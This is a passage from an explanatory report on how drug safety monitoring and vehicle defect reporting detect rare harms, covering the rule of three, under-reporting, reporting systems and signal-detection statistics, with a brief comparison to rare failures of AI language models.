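# Drug Safety Monitoring and Vehicle Defect Reporting as Ways to Detect One-in-a-Million Harms, and What They Imply for AI

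## Why rare harms go unseen before a product is sold

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is the search for harms from medicines and vaccines after they go on sale. Vehicle regulators search for defects in cars in a similar way, using owners' complaints and manufacturers' records. Drug companies test their products before sale in trials that may enrol tens of thousands of people. Those trials catch most of the common harms, but they cannot be relied on to catch very rare ones, because a harm that affects one person in a million will probably not occur in a trial of that size.

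Suppose a product injures one user in a million. Write p for that chance, 0.000001. Each person escapes injury with probability 1 − p. If n people use the product, and one person's luck has no bearing on another's, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a test on n people turns up at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a drug injures one person in a million, a trial of 20,000 people has about a 2% chance of including even one injury. Even a trial of a million people would have a 37% chance of including none.

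### What a clean trial rules out

A regulator with a finished trial in hand has the opposite problem. The trial found no cases; how common could the harm still be? In 1983 the Canadian statistician Hanley published a rule of thumb for this, the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to their fellow surgeons. The idea is to look for the largest risk at which a clean result would still come up one time in twenty. That means solving

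(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. The approximation is good for any n above 30, and at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series had reported a blood vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. Under the rule, the risk of such an injury could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in some series and 12 in 100 in others. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on one such study.

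Vaccine trials are much bigger. Johnson & Johnson's main COVID-19 trial gave the vaccine to 19,630 people and a placebo to 19,691, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. If none of about 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular injury, the true rate could still be 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. That is 150 times as common as one in a million. If 100 million people then got the vaccine, the trial result would be compatible with anywhere from no injuries to 15,000.

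| People tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000,000 harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200,000 harm | Highest plausible rate if no case appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 10% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 600,000 | 45% | 95% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine turned out to have a harm in this range. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* lists 17 cases of a rare clotting syndrome in pooled reports after 7.98 million US doses, or roughly one case per 470,000 doses. At that rate, the trial had about a 4% chance of including even one case, and one case would have been hard to distinguish from coincidence.

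A separate and often larger difficulty is telling injuries the drug caused from those that would have happened anyway. Most injuries that a drug can cause also occur without it, at what epidemiologists call the background rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years. If no patient's liver fails, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 1,000 per year. But livers fail in the general population at perhaps 1 in 100,000 per year, so the trial shows only that the drug does not multiply the risk more than a hundredfold.

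To detect a smaller increase, a trial would need more participants than any company could recruit. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, has a background rate of about 1 in 100,000. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* estimates that detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 4.7 million people. If half of them were vaccinated, there would be about 47 cases in that group and 24 in the other, which is roughly where a difference starts to look like more than chance. The two mRNA vaccine trials of 2020, with more than 43,500 and more than 30,000 participants, were too small to detect myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* puts its rate at under 1 in 10,000 vaccinated people.

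The 3/n upper limit holds only for people like those in the trial, over the length of the trial. Vaccine trials mostly recruit healthy volunteers, include few pregnant or immunocompromised people, and end too early to detect late effects, so the real risk to some users may be higher than 3/n. It is also easy to mistake the upper limit for an estimate of the risk. Hammad and colleagues point out that regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three when they label the frequency of a harm found only after the product went on sale. A drug tested on 3,000 people could then carry a label of "up to 1 in 1,000" for a harm that happens to one patient in a million.

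*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues on statistical grounds against choosing a bound for caution, because the bound can backfire when used in a further calculation. It recommends starting instead from everything already known about similar products. This is sound advice for a new version of an old drug, but it helps much less with a harm that nobody has described before, as was the case with the clotting syndrome.

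### Why one doctor or one driver cannot see it either

Once the product is on sale, millions of people use it and the rare injuries start to occur, but they are scattered. A family doctor who gives the same vaccine to 2,000 patients has a 0.2% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million injury. A doctor who does see one has 1,999 other patients who are well, and little reason to suspect the vaccine, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. A car owner has even less to go on, with one car and perhaps one serious crash in a lifetime. The owner can't know how the same part behaved in other people's crashes, and an injury from a faulty part looks like an injury from the crash itself.

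Unlike one-in-a-million harms, the disasters behind modern drug regulation involved harm frequent enough for a single doctor to notice. In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. He did not test the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require him to. Ballentine (1981) reports in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that more than 100 people died in 15 states, and that one physician, A.S. Calhoun, lost six of his patients. Doctors in Tulsa had reported a cluster of deaths by October 11, about five weeks after the first shipments. Inspectors then recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

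The harm from thalidomide took longer to detect. The drug went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and more than 50 countries adopted it. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, which normally affect about 1.5% of babies, had affected up to 20% of those whose mothers took the drug, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. At the 20% rate, ten births would include about two malformed babies, while at the normal rate they would usually include none. By then, cases had been appearing in Germany for two years. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives an estimate of 12,000 affected infants, of whom 40% died. Even a thirteenfold increase in a conspicuous injury can therefore continue for a long time before anyone connects it to its cause. McBride would probably not have noticed a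 drug that only doubled the rate of a common problem.

Doctors sometimes detect very rare harms. *Case reports as early safety signals* recounts how two small groups of physicians and scientists, none of them drug safety specialists, first identified the clotting syndrome that followed some COVID-19 vaccines. Their handful of patients had a strange combination of signs: clots in unusual places, a shortage of the blood cells that normally form clots, and a telltale antibody. A few cases can be enough when a harm is this distinctive and the patients reach a specialist who runs the right test, but not when it looks like an ordinary heart attack.

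### From one in a million to a thousand a day

A tiny risk per user can still mean many injured people. The total depends on exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. A family that drives 30,000 kilometres a year should expect ten times as many punctures as one that drives 3,000 on the same roads. Regulators measure exposure in doses for vaccines and in miles or vehicle-years for cars.

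If a billion people each use a product once a day, and one use in a million leads to harm, there will be about 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year. A pre-sale test covering 20,000 uses would still have had a 98% chance of finding no cases.

AI systems that answer written requests come close to these conditions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day. Some requests are far more likely than others to draw out a bad answer, so they give each one its own probability. The chance of at least one failure in n requests becomes

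1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the same formula as before when all the probabilities are equal. Over enough requests, very small values of p add up to near certainty.

### Pooling the cases

If no single observer can see the pattern, somebody has to collect cases from many observers and look at them together. In drug safety, these cases are called adverse events. The *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A man who slips on ice and breaks his wrist the day after a flu shot has had an adverse event. The definition is deliberately broad because if doctors reported only the injuries they already believed a drug had caused, nobody would learn of the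 unsuspected ones.

When the collected events start to form a pattern, regulators call it a signal, meaning there is enough evidence that the product may cause harm to justify checking. For example, if three customers of the same café fall ill on the same evening, that is a reason to inspect the kitchen, though the inspection may find nothing wrong.

Most of these collections wait for reports to come in, but active surveillance looks for cases, including those nobody reported. In medicine this often means searching insurance claims or hospital records, which cover very large populations and show what happened to people before a treatment as well as after it. *The incidence of thrombosis with co-occurring thrombocytopenia prior to the SARS-CoV2 pandemic* used such records to establish how often clots and low platelet counts had occurred together before any COVID-19 vaccine existed. Claims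 contain little besides billing codes, so there are no scans or laboratory results to confirm the diagnosis.

The main reporting systems grew out of the two drug disasters. Sulfanilamide led the US Congress to pass the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Under that law Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market. The scandal abroad still led to amendments in 1962 that required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, which receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. The World Health Organization began pooling national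 reports from ten countries in 1968. The European Medicines Agency now runs EudraVigilance, a shared database for the EU.

In the United States, vaccine reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA manages with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Drug reports went to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when the FDA replaced it with a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays the VAERS data. Until then, the agency had been handling about six million reports a year across seven databases. In October 2026 the US health department announced an updated system for monitoring vaccine injuries, along with payments to doctors who report them (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The equivalent for cars is the defects office of the National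 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1974 Congress required manufacturers to report safety defects, and in 2000 it added regular reports on deaths and injuries linked to their vehicles.

Gailmard and colleagues argue that governments should build a reporting system of this kind for AI, whose rare failures also tend to appear only after release. Drug and car regulators can usually establish what the product was, how much people used it and what the injury was. How well their methods can work for AI depends on whether anyone can establish the same things about a conversation with a chatbot.

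## How reports of harm are collected and what they miss

Suppose a 52-year-old woman starts taking a new blood pressure drug, and six weeks later her liver fails. The FDA will learn of it only if someone reports it, and US law requires neither her nor her doctor to do so. Either of them can submit a form called MedWatch online or by mail, fax or phone, or can tell the drug's manufacturer.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to report any harm that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it. Serious harms include death, hospital admission, lasting disability and birth defects. A harm is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only something milder or vaguer. If the label mentions raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected.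 The company must then investigate and report anything new within 15 calendar days of learning it.

Companies report all other cases in batches, every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The wording of the label therefore determines how fast the FDA learns of a case. Once the label lists liver failure, a report of the next case can wait more than a year, even if such cases are becoming more common than expected. Companies must keep their records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if they fail to report. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

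For vaccines, federal law also requires doctors to report particular events that occur within a set time after vaccination, and anything that the manufacturer's package insert gives as a reason not to give another dose. According to FDA's *Vaccine Safety Questions and Answers*, the law specifies no penalties for failing to report. Vaccine makers have the same 15-day deadline as drug companies, but send their reports to VAERS.

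### From a story to an entry in a database

A company's report should give the patient's age, sex, weight and medical history, the dose and dates of treatment, the batch number, any other medicines, and a short account of what happened. It should also record whether the harm faded when the patient stopped the drug and whether it returned when she restarted it. If both happened, that is strong evidence that the drug caused the harm in that patient, but doctors would not restart a drug that might have destroyed a patient's liver.

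Many reports are incomplete, and some are wrong or ambiguous. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, examined the FDA's new public dashboard on the day it opened. The dashboard held 32.8 million drug reports, of which 38.5% did not give the patient's age and 12.4% did not give the patient's sex. De, an FDA official, describes other problems in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. Some reports date the harm before the treatment began. Others enter two cancer drugs as a single product that does not exist, or give a brand name shared by two unrelated medicines.

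Before anyone can count cases, someone has to translate each report into standard terms. Regulators use a shared vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Standard Operating Procedures for COVID-19* (2021), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes this process for the COVID-19 vaccines. Contractor staff numbered every report and assigned a code to each symptom and diagnosis. They requested medical records for all serious reports and added codes when the records arrived. CDC doctors reviewed the most worrying conditions, checking the diagnosis against a written case definition where one existed.

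The choice of codes affects what a search finds. To find reports of clotting disorders, the CDC's staff had to search for 26 terms, from "thrombosis" to "cavernous sinus thrombosis". A search for the general term alone would have missed patients whose doctors had given a more specific diagnosis.

The woman, her doctor and the company may all report the same liver failure. The company's first report and its follow-ups must carry one case number, which lets the FDA file them as versions of a single case. A report from her husband would not share that number, so staff could match it to the company's only by details such as her age, the dates and the diagnosis, which reporters often leave out. De warns that the FDA's database contains many duplicates. VAERS treats the first report for a given patient, vaccine and dose as primary and any later ones as secondary.

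### Complaints about cars

Car owners can complain to NHTSA online or by phone, but they don't have to either. Until 2000, manufacturers did not have to send the agency regular summaries of the claims and complaints they received. That year Bridgestone/Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The tread could peel away at speed, and when it did, the car often rolled over. Ford had begun replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but American law did not require it to tell NHTSA.

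Congress responded within months by passing the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Manufacturers now have five days to tell NHTSA once they decide on a safety recall or similar campaign abroad. The act also created the Early Warning Reporting system, under which they send the agency data every quarter. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* lists the contents:

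- production figures
- information on each incident in which someone claims that a vehicle caused a death or injury
- total numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints and warranty claims
- total numbers of field reports, which are accounts of faults that dealers, company staff and others send to the manufacturer
- copies of some field reports, such as those that involve a fire or a rollover

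Warranty claims are useful because they do not depend on anyone suspecting a defect. Owners file them to get free repairs, so a part that fails early may show up in the claims before it injures anybody.

The data arrive slowly, though. A 2004 NHTSA rule gave manufacturers 60 days after each quarter ends to report, and another 15 days to submit copies of field reports. If a company receives a death claim on January 1, NHTSA may not learn of it until the end of May. That is about ten times as long as a drug company has to report a serious and unexpected harm. Small manufacturers have to report death claims, but not the rest of the data. The public sees only some of the data, because NHTSA keeps warranty and field report data confidential.

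### The cases that nobody reports

The standard estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies searched intensively for drug reactions, for instance on hospital wards, and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

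Even serious drug reactions usually go unreported. In general practice, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. Studies of a specific severe reaction to a specific drug found a median of 85%.

No better overall figure seems to exist. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in June 2026, still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5–10% of reactions. Reporting rates in studies of single conditions vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels off in sheets. Only 4% of the episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre,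 doctors had reported almost 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Reports to VAERS are estimated to capture a larger share of harms than reports about drugs do, at least for severe harms. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compared its reporting rates with rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an active surveillance system based on patients' medical records. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS captured 13% to 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

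Regulators can't easily correct for under-reporting because the share of cases that goes unreported varies, and there is usually no way to tell what it is for a new harm. Sixty reports would mean about 330 real cases if 82% were missing and 3,000 if 98% were. If the missing share were always 94%, regulators could multiply the number of reports by about 17.

### Publicity and coincidence

The share of cases that people report also changes over time. When a harm is in the news, patients and doctors report cases they would otherwise not have reported, including old ones. Regulators call this stimulated reporting. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that people who hear about side effects may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. Lawsuits can have the same effect. The heartburn drug Zantac left the US market in 2020 over a possible cancer risk,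 and thousands of former users sued. Lakhan found 356,186 reports that name Zantac, more than for metformin, one of the most widely used diabetes drugs. The lawsuits probably explain a good part of that total, although Lakhan does not test this.

Publicity also prompts people to report real cases that would otherwise go unreported. VAERS captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, which was heavily covered in the press, but only 13% after ordinary flu vaccine. In early 2021 the CDC was encouraging reports from health workers and nursing homes, the first groups to get the COVID-19 vaccines, and it planned to measure how many more reports this produced. More complete reporting is welcome, but it makes a heavily publicised product look more dangerous than an obscure one with the same risk.

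Many reports describe harms that would have happened anyway. American babies get most of their early vaccines between two and six months of age, which is also when they are most at risk of seizures and sudden infant death. The VAERS data guide notes that some babies will therefore have a seizure or die suddenly soon after a vaccination by coincidence, but it still asks doctors to report these cases.

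The number of coincidences can be large. If 50 million people get a vaccine, then at the background rate of 1 in 100,000 a year about 58 of them will develop Guillain-Barré syndrome in the following six weeks, even if the vaccine is harmless:

50,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) × (6 / 52) ≈ 58

Close study of individual patients does not reliably show whether a drug caused the harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients had received the drug, attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo.

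### Why the reports give neither a rate nor a cause

Under-reporting and coincidence combine in a way that makes a raw count very hard to read. Let B be the number of coincidental cases, C the number that the product caused, and s the share of all cases that people report. Leaving duplicates aside, the number of reports is

R = s × (B + C)

The regulator sees only R. Suppose 35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome arrive after those 50 million vaccinations. If people reported 60% of cases, the 58 coincidental cases alone would produce that many reports, and the vaccine may have harmed nobody. If they reported 12%, there were about 292 cases, and the vaccine caused about 234 of them, or one for every 214,000 people vaccinated. Both percentages lie within the range that researchers found for VAERS. The reporting rate s may also differ between coincidental cases and those the vaccine caused, since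 doctors are more likely to report a harm they already suspect.

This calculation requires knowing how many people got the vaccine, and the CDC usually doesn't. The COVID-19 vaccines were an exception because the CDC received reliable counts of the doses given during the emergency. The FDA's drug reports contain no such figure. Humira, an arthritis drug, has the most reports of any product in Lakhan's ranking, at 662,612, but that partly reflects how many people have taken it and for how long. The public VAERS database also lacks the background rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System*.

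The agencies acknowledge these limits. De's slides state that doctors and patients should not use the number of reports to judge how likely a side effect is. The CDC states that VAERS data alone cannot show whether a vaccine caused an event, and that most of the reported events turn out, when investigated, to be unrelated to vaccination. Both agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate. Statistical methods can correct for some of the distortion, but firmly establishing cause usually requires other data.

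### Tracing a case back to the product

To detect a bad batch of an otherwise safe product, investigators need to know which batch the injured person used. American law requires anyone who gives a vaccine to enter its manufacturer and batch number (the "lot number") in a permanent record. If reports cluster, the CDC can ask the FDA for a list of batches that may be of concern. Outsiders have more trouble interpreting the reports because companies keep batch sizes secret, and a batch with many reports may be contaminated or just large. For ordinary drugs, the report form has a space for the batch number, but a patient who has thrown away the packet cannot fill it in.

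Cars are much easier to trace. Each has a 17-character vehicle identification number. NHTSA asks for it when owners complain, and manufacturers include it in their reports of deaths and injuries. From that number, the manufacturer can look up when and where it built the car, and often which supplier's parts it used. Tyres also carry a code that shows which factory made them and in which week. In the Firestone case, those codes let the company single out one factory, in Decatur, Illinois, for part of the recall.

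| | Drugs | Vaccines | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; doctors, for listed events | Manufacturer |
| Deadline for a serious new harm | 15 days | 15 days | 60 days after the quarter ends |
| Identifier | Batch number, if the reporter has it | Batch number, in the patient's record | Number unique to each car |
| Exposure | Not in the reports | Usually unknown | Production figures in the quarterly data |

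Production figures are only a rough measure of exposure, because they do not measure how far people drive, but they give NHTSA a denominator that the FDA lacks.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On May 8, 2025, the CDC and FDA began publishing the secondary reports in VAERS as well as the primary ones. The public can now see what a second doctor wrote about a case, or how the patient fared later. But the added reports describe cases already in the downloadable files, so anyone who counts rows will now count some patients twice.

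The main change for drugs is that the FDA now publishes new reports in real time instead of every quarter, through a monitoring system it launched in March 2026. It expects the system to save about $120 million over five years. The agency planned to add reports on medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May 2026, and it intends to use AI tools to remove personal details from reports and digitise paper ones. The new dashboard no longer separates manufacturers' reports from those of health professionals. Lakhan notes that it counts both as coming from health professionals, so the 48.8% of reports in that category include an unknown number that companies were required to send.

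Publishing reports faster does not improve their quality, which still depends on staff who track down hospital records and check diagnoses. In March 2025 the US health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA and 2,400 at the CDC.

The rules for ordinary cars have changed less. A 2025 NHTSA notice restates the early warning requirements that grew out of the Firestone recall. Manufacturers must report claims of death and injury, and the numbers of complaints, warranty claims and field reports.

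## How a signal is found in a pile of reports

Regulators receive far more reports than their staff can read closely, so they use statistics to decide which ones a doctor should review. Disproportionality analysis and shrinkage need only the reports. Observed-to-expected analysis also needs the number of people who used the product and the background rate of the harm. Active surveillance uses medical records instead of reports.

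### Comparing a drug with all the others

The reports do not show how many people took a drug, but they do show what share of its reports mention a particular harm. If liver failure makes up a much larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, that is disproportionality. To measure it, analysts sort every report in the database into a two-by-two table. This one is invented:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports without liver failure |
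|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 1,980 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,994 | d = 995,006 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 1% / 0.3% = 3.3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = 3.4

The two are almost equal whenever the harm makes up a small part of the reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR comes from

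ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

which gives a range of 2.2 to 5.2 here. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from 1/a, so the width of the range depends on how many reports name both the drug and the harm.

These ratios partly avoid the problem of under-reporting. If people report only 5% of the harms that follow Drug X, then a and b shrink by the same factor and the ratio does not change. The ROR is also unaffected if doctors report liver failure more reliably than rashes, as long as the difference is the same for every drug.

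Analysts then need a threshold, and a common one requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what it would look like if the drug and the harm were unrelated, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance about one time in 20. For Drug X it is 33. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a 2026 study of Japanese reports on antibiotics, still uses this rule but adds a correction for the number of comparisons. Checking 5,000 harmless combinations with a test that is wrong one time in 20 would produce about 250 false alerts. The correction moves the cut-off so that false alerts should make up no more than about 5% of the combinations that pass.

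Another common rule requires at least three reports and a lower confidence limit for the ROR above 1. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, an October 2026 study of two cancer drugs given together, uses this rule. An alert under either rule only prompts a reviewer to read the reports and decide whether there is a signal worth investigating.

Most alerts are false alarms. In *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues tested the ROR on the EU's database against a list of 37,154 known adverse reactions, only 7,256 of which had any reports in the database. With a minimum of three reports, the method produced 46,309 alerts, of which 4,577 matched a known reaction. Those matches covered 63% of the known reactions that had reports, but made up only about a tenth of the alerts.

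For reactions that came to light only after a drug went on sale, 3% of the alerts were right. Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five removed 8,489 alerts but missed 64 real reactions. The list of known reactions cannot include harms that nobody has confirmed, so some of the alerts counted as false may be true.

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) concludes that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. If the threshold is too low, reviewers waste time on flukes, and if it is too high, they detect real harms late or never. To cut false alerts, it recommends requiring more reports and keeping the threshold for the lower confidence limit at 1, because a higher one could hide a real but modest increase in risk.

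### How the ratios mislead

A drug's disproportionality depends on the reports about other drugs. Suppose lawsuits over another drug add 7,000 reports of liver failure to the invented database. Liver failure's share of the other drugs' reports rises from 0.3% to 1%, and Drug X's PRR falls from 3.3 to 1.0, though Drug X is as dangerous as before. Analysts call this masking. The large influx of Zantac reports in the FDA's database makes this a realistic worry.

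Publicity about Drug X itself can have the same effect. If a newspaper story about a harmless rash brings in 5,000 extra rash reports, liver failure drops to 0.3% of Drug X's reports and the PRR again falls to about 1.

The comparison can also make a safe drug look dangerous. Patients who take a drug for hepatitis already have diseased livers, so liver failure will make up a large share of its reports even if the drug never causes it. A children's medicine may appear to cause ear infections because most of the other reports in the database concern adults. EMA advises analysts with large databases to calculate the ratios separately by age group and by region, which finds more real reactions and gives fewer false alerts. In a small database this can leave too few reports in each group.

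A signal can also be missed when reports describe the same harm in different terms. If ten doctors use five terms for one harm, no single term may have enough reports to stand out. Li and Zhao (2020), in *Adverse Event Enrichment Tests Using VAERS*, tried to solve this by ranking every harm by its reporting ratio and testing whether related harms cluster near the top. They compared the inhaled flu vaccine, which contains weakened live virus, with the injected one. Both of their tests pointed to infections and other disorders of the airways, including known side effects such as a blocked nose.

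For a combined hepatitis A and B vaccine, however, one test pointed to nerve disorders and the other to muscle and joint problems. EMA considers that no official grouping of terms has worked better than the individual terms, but it allows analysts to merge terms that a doctor could easily confuse.

### What three reports are worth

A ratio based on a few reports can be enormous and mean very little. Take another invented drug, with only 100 reports in a database of a million. Three of them mention a skin disease that appears in 1,000 reports overall. The number expected if the drug and the disease were unrelated is

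E = (reports on the drug × reports of the disease) / all reports = 100 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1

Three reports are therefore 30 times as many as expected. With one fewer report, the ratio would be 20. The FDA uses more advanced methods than the PRR partly because the PRR does not adjust for small counts.

Shrinkage does make such an allowance, by pulling ratios based on few reports towards 1. The WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, uses a measure called the information component (IC). R Documentation's *Information component* gives the formula, where O is the observed number of reports:

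IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. The added halves act like a small amount of earlier evidence that the drug is ordinary. They matter a great deal when O is 3 and hardly at all when O is 300.

Analysts usually look at the lower end of the 95% interval rather than at the IC itself. The exact calculation uses a gamma distribution, but *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of reports on a class of diabetes drugs, gives a shortcut:

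lower limit = IC − 3.3 / √(O + 0.5) − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

A combination raises an alert if this limit is above 0 on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to a ratio above 1. The table applies the formulas to five invented combinations and gives all values as ordinary ratios.

| Reports | Expected | Ratio without shrinkage | Ratio with shrinkage | Lower limit with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
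| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The third row has three reports where chance would produce one. This just passes the PRR rule, with a PRR of 3.0 and a chi-squared of 4.0, but it raises no alert after shrinkage. Shrinkage still gives an alert for three reports where chance would produce 0.1, although it makes the ratio much smaller. Fewer than three reports never raise an alert, however small E is.

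The FDA's version, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, estimates from the whole database how widely such ratios usually vary. It then shrinks each ratio accordingly, instead of adding a fixed half. The FDA looks at EB05, the lower end of a 90% interval around the result. An EB05 above 2 gives it 95% confidence that people are reporting the harm with that drug at more than twice the expected rate. This threshold is stricter than the lower limit of 1 that the EMA favours, so it misses more harms but produces fewer false alerts.

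Shrinkage corrects only for chance, not for duplicate reports, masking or publicity. It also means that when a new drug does cause a rare disease, more people are injured before its ratio crosses the signal threshold.

### Counting the coincidences

When regulators know how many people used a product, they can compare the number of cases with the number that coincidence would produce:

expected cases = people exposed × risk window × background rate

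The risk window is the period after use in which the harm could plausibly appear. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of observed cases divided by the number expected.

Suppose two million people get a vaccine. A nerve disorder normally affects 2 people in 100,000 each year, and doctors find 12 cases within 42 days of vaccination.

expected cases = 2,000,000 × (42 / 365) × (2 / 100,000) = 4.6

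The ratio is 12 / 4.6, or 2.6. If the vaccine were harmless, 12 or more cases would occur about 0.3% of the time, which looks like good evidence. But somebody had to choose the 42 days and the background rate. Say that 9 of the 12 cases occurred in the first 14 days, and that the total had reached 17 by day 90. The same patients then give these ratios:

| Risk window | Cases | Background 1 per 100,000 | Background 2 per 100,000 | Background 4 per 100,000 |
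|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 42 days | 12 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 17 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

A window that is too long dilutes the real cases with coincidental ones, and one that is too short leaves out late cases. Analysts who choose the window after seeing the case dates can make almost any vaccine look dangerous, so they should set it beforehand from what they know of the biology. Doubling the background rate halves the ratio. At a background rate of 4 per 100,000, 12 or more cases in 42 days would occur by chance about one time in five.

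Estimates of the background rate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they depend on country, age, season and how doctors record the diagnosis. The rate should come from people similar to those who got the vaccine. If a vaccination campaign starts with nursing homes, the general population's background rate will be far too low for strokes and much too high for sports injuries.

Even careful adjustment may leave systematic error. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) listed 93 conditions that flu vaccines almost certainly do not cause, such as a bruised toe. They used American health records to compare how often these conditions appeared in the 28 days after people got the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine with a background rate, taken from the 28 days after a randomly chosen clinic visit in the previous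 season and adjusted for age and sex. The ratios should have been close to 1, but they varied widely and tended to be too high.

Under-reporting lowers the ratio when the cases come from spontaneous reports, so a ratio below 1 gives little reassurance unless regulators know that most cases were reported.

### Checking medical records every week

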